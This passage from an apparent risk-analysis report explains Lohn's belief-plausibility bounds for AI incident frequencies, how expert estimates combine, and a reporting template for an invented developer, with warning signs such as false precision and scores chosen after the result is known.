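In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so the chance is at most 4/6, which is called Plausibility. Asked for a single probability, the person might say 1/3, based on the sides they have seen, but that would hide that they know nothing about the other three.

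Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

An analyst can use the same approach for an incident frequency. If the analyst knows only that a developer's frequency is between 0.1 and 0.9 incidents a year, the chance of at least one incident next year is between 1 − exp(−0.1), or 10%, and 1 − exp(−0.9), or 59%. Lohn's three numbers are then 0.095 for an incident, 0.407 for none and 0.498 for ignorance.

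To reduce this to one probability, the analyst has to decide what to do with the 0.498. If 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely, the chance of an incident is 34%. If every frequency between them is equally likely, it is 38%. Lohn's conversion divides the certainty of an incident by the sum of the two certainties, which gives 19%. The analyst has no evidence for choosing between these figures, so it is more honest to report the range from 10% to 59%.

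The same bounds also limit the chance of a bad year:

| Next year | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one incident | 10% | 59% |
| At least two | 0.5% | 23% |
| At least three | 0.02% | 6% |

The table is a simple version of a probability box, another tool Lohn mentions, which puts limits on a whole distribution. An insurer that will accept up to a 10% chance of three or more incidents can write the policy without knowing more about the frequency, but one that will accept only 2% needs better evidence.

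The analyst may also doubt the bounds. If the analyst considers their source 80% reliable, Lohn's method multiplies both certainties by 0.8 and adds the remainder to ignorance. This widens the range for the probability of at least one incident to between 8% and 67%.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts have certainties of 0.045 and 0.06 of a catastrophe, and each assigns 0.7 to ignorance. If their evidence is independent, the combined certainty is about 0.08, higher than either expert's own. If they are interpreting the same evidence, a method similar to averaging gives 0.052. People who study incidents at AI developers have mostly read the same few disclosures, so treating their estimates as independent would count that evidence more than once.

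Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining evidence can give different and even paradoxical answers, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. When sources conflict, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be the lowest and highest possible probabilities. Lohn is mainly concerned with catastrophes and accepts that ordinary probability often works for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to count. A developer with several years of good logs can therefore use an ordinary distribution for common incidents and bounds for those that have rarely or never happened.

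### A reporting template

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and see which parts rest on judgement. The table fills in a report for the invented developer, with invented evidence for its grades:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system run by or for the developer enters an outside party's computer or account without permission; cases from one faulty set-up count once |
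| Exposure | 250 set-ups next year, from the test plan |
| Starting figure and source | 0.25 incidents a year, from logs of set-ups, published human-error rates and expert judgement; 90% range 0.06 to 1.1 |
| Scores and evidence, fixed on 1 January | Time pressure F: the review backlog grew and staff used unreviewed environments. Communication D: warnings took two weeks to reach a decision-maker. Work practice and supervision C: audit found ordinary conditions |
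| Multiplier and its range | 1.6, for the check only; 1.15 to 2.36 with narrower and wider published ranges |
| Result without adjustment | 0.25 incidents a year |
| Result with adjustment | 0.40 incidents a year, or 1.02 if the multiplier applies to all three steps |
| What would change the estimate | One incident next year would raise 0.40 to 0.67; a year without incidents would lower it to 0.22 |
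| Suitable uses | Choosing which barrier to improve, but not testing a limit of 0.3 a year |

When analysts disagree about an assumption, they should report a separate result for each version of it. Touzet and colleagues describe Paté-Cornell's scale of methods for handling uncertainty, in which the most complete method produces a family of risk curves. The distance between the curves shows how much the sources disagree, which a single combined curve would hide.

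False precision is an easily spotted sign of a bad estimate. Reporting 0.397 incidents a year implies that the analyst knows the rate to three decimal places, when the starting frequency could be wrong by a factor of four. Rounding to 0.4 helps only if the report also gives the range.

Incident counts without a denominator are another warning sign. A developer that reports half as many incidents as last year should also report the exposure for both years and explain how staff looked for incidents.

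It is harder to tell when someone has chosen the scores after seeing the answer. Suppose the developer learns that its estimate of 0.40 is above the regulator's limit of 0.3. If it replaces the range of 0.2–5 times the average with 0.5–2 times, the multiplier falls from 1.6 to 1.15 and the estimate to 0.29, just below the limit. Both ranges are in BORA's published table, so a reader of the final report would see nothing unusual. To prevent this, the developer can give an outsider dated copies of the grades, weights and ranges before anyone calculates the result.
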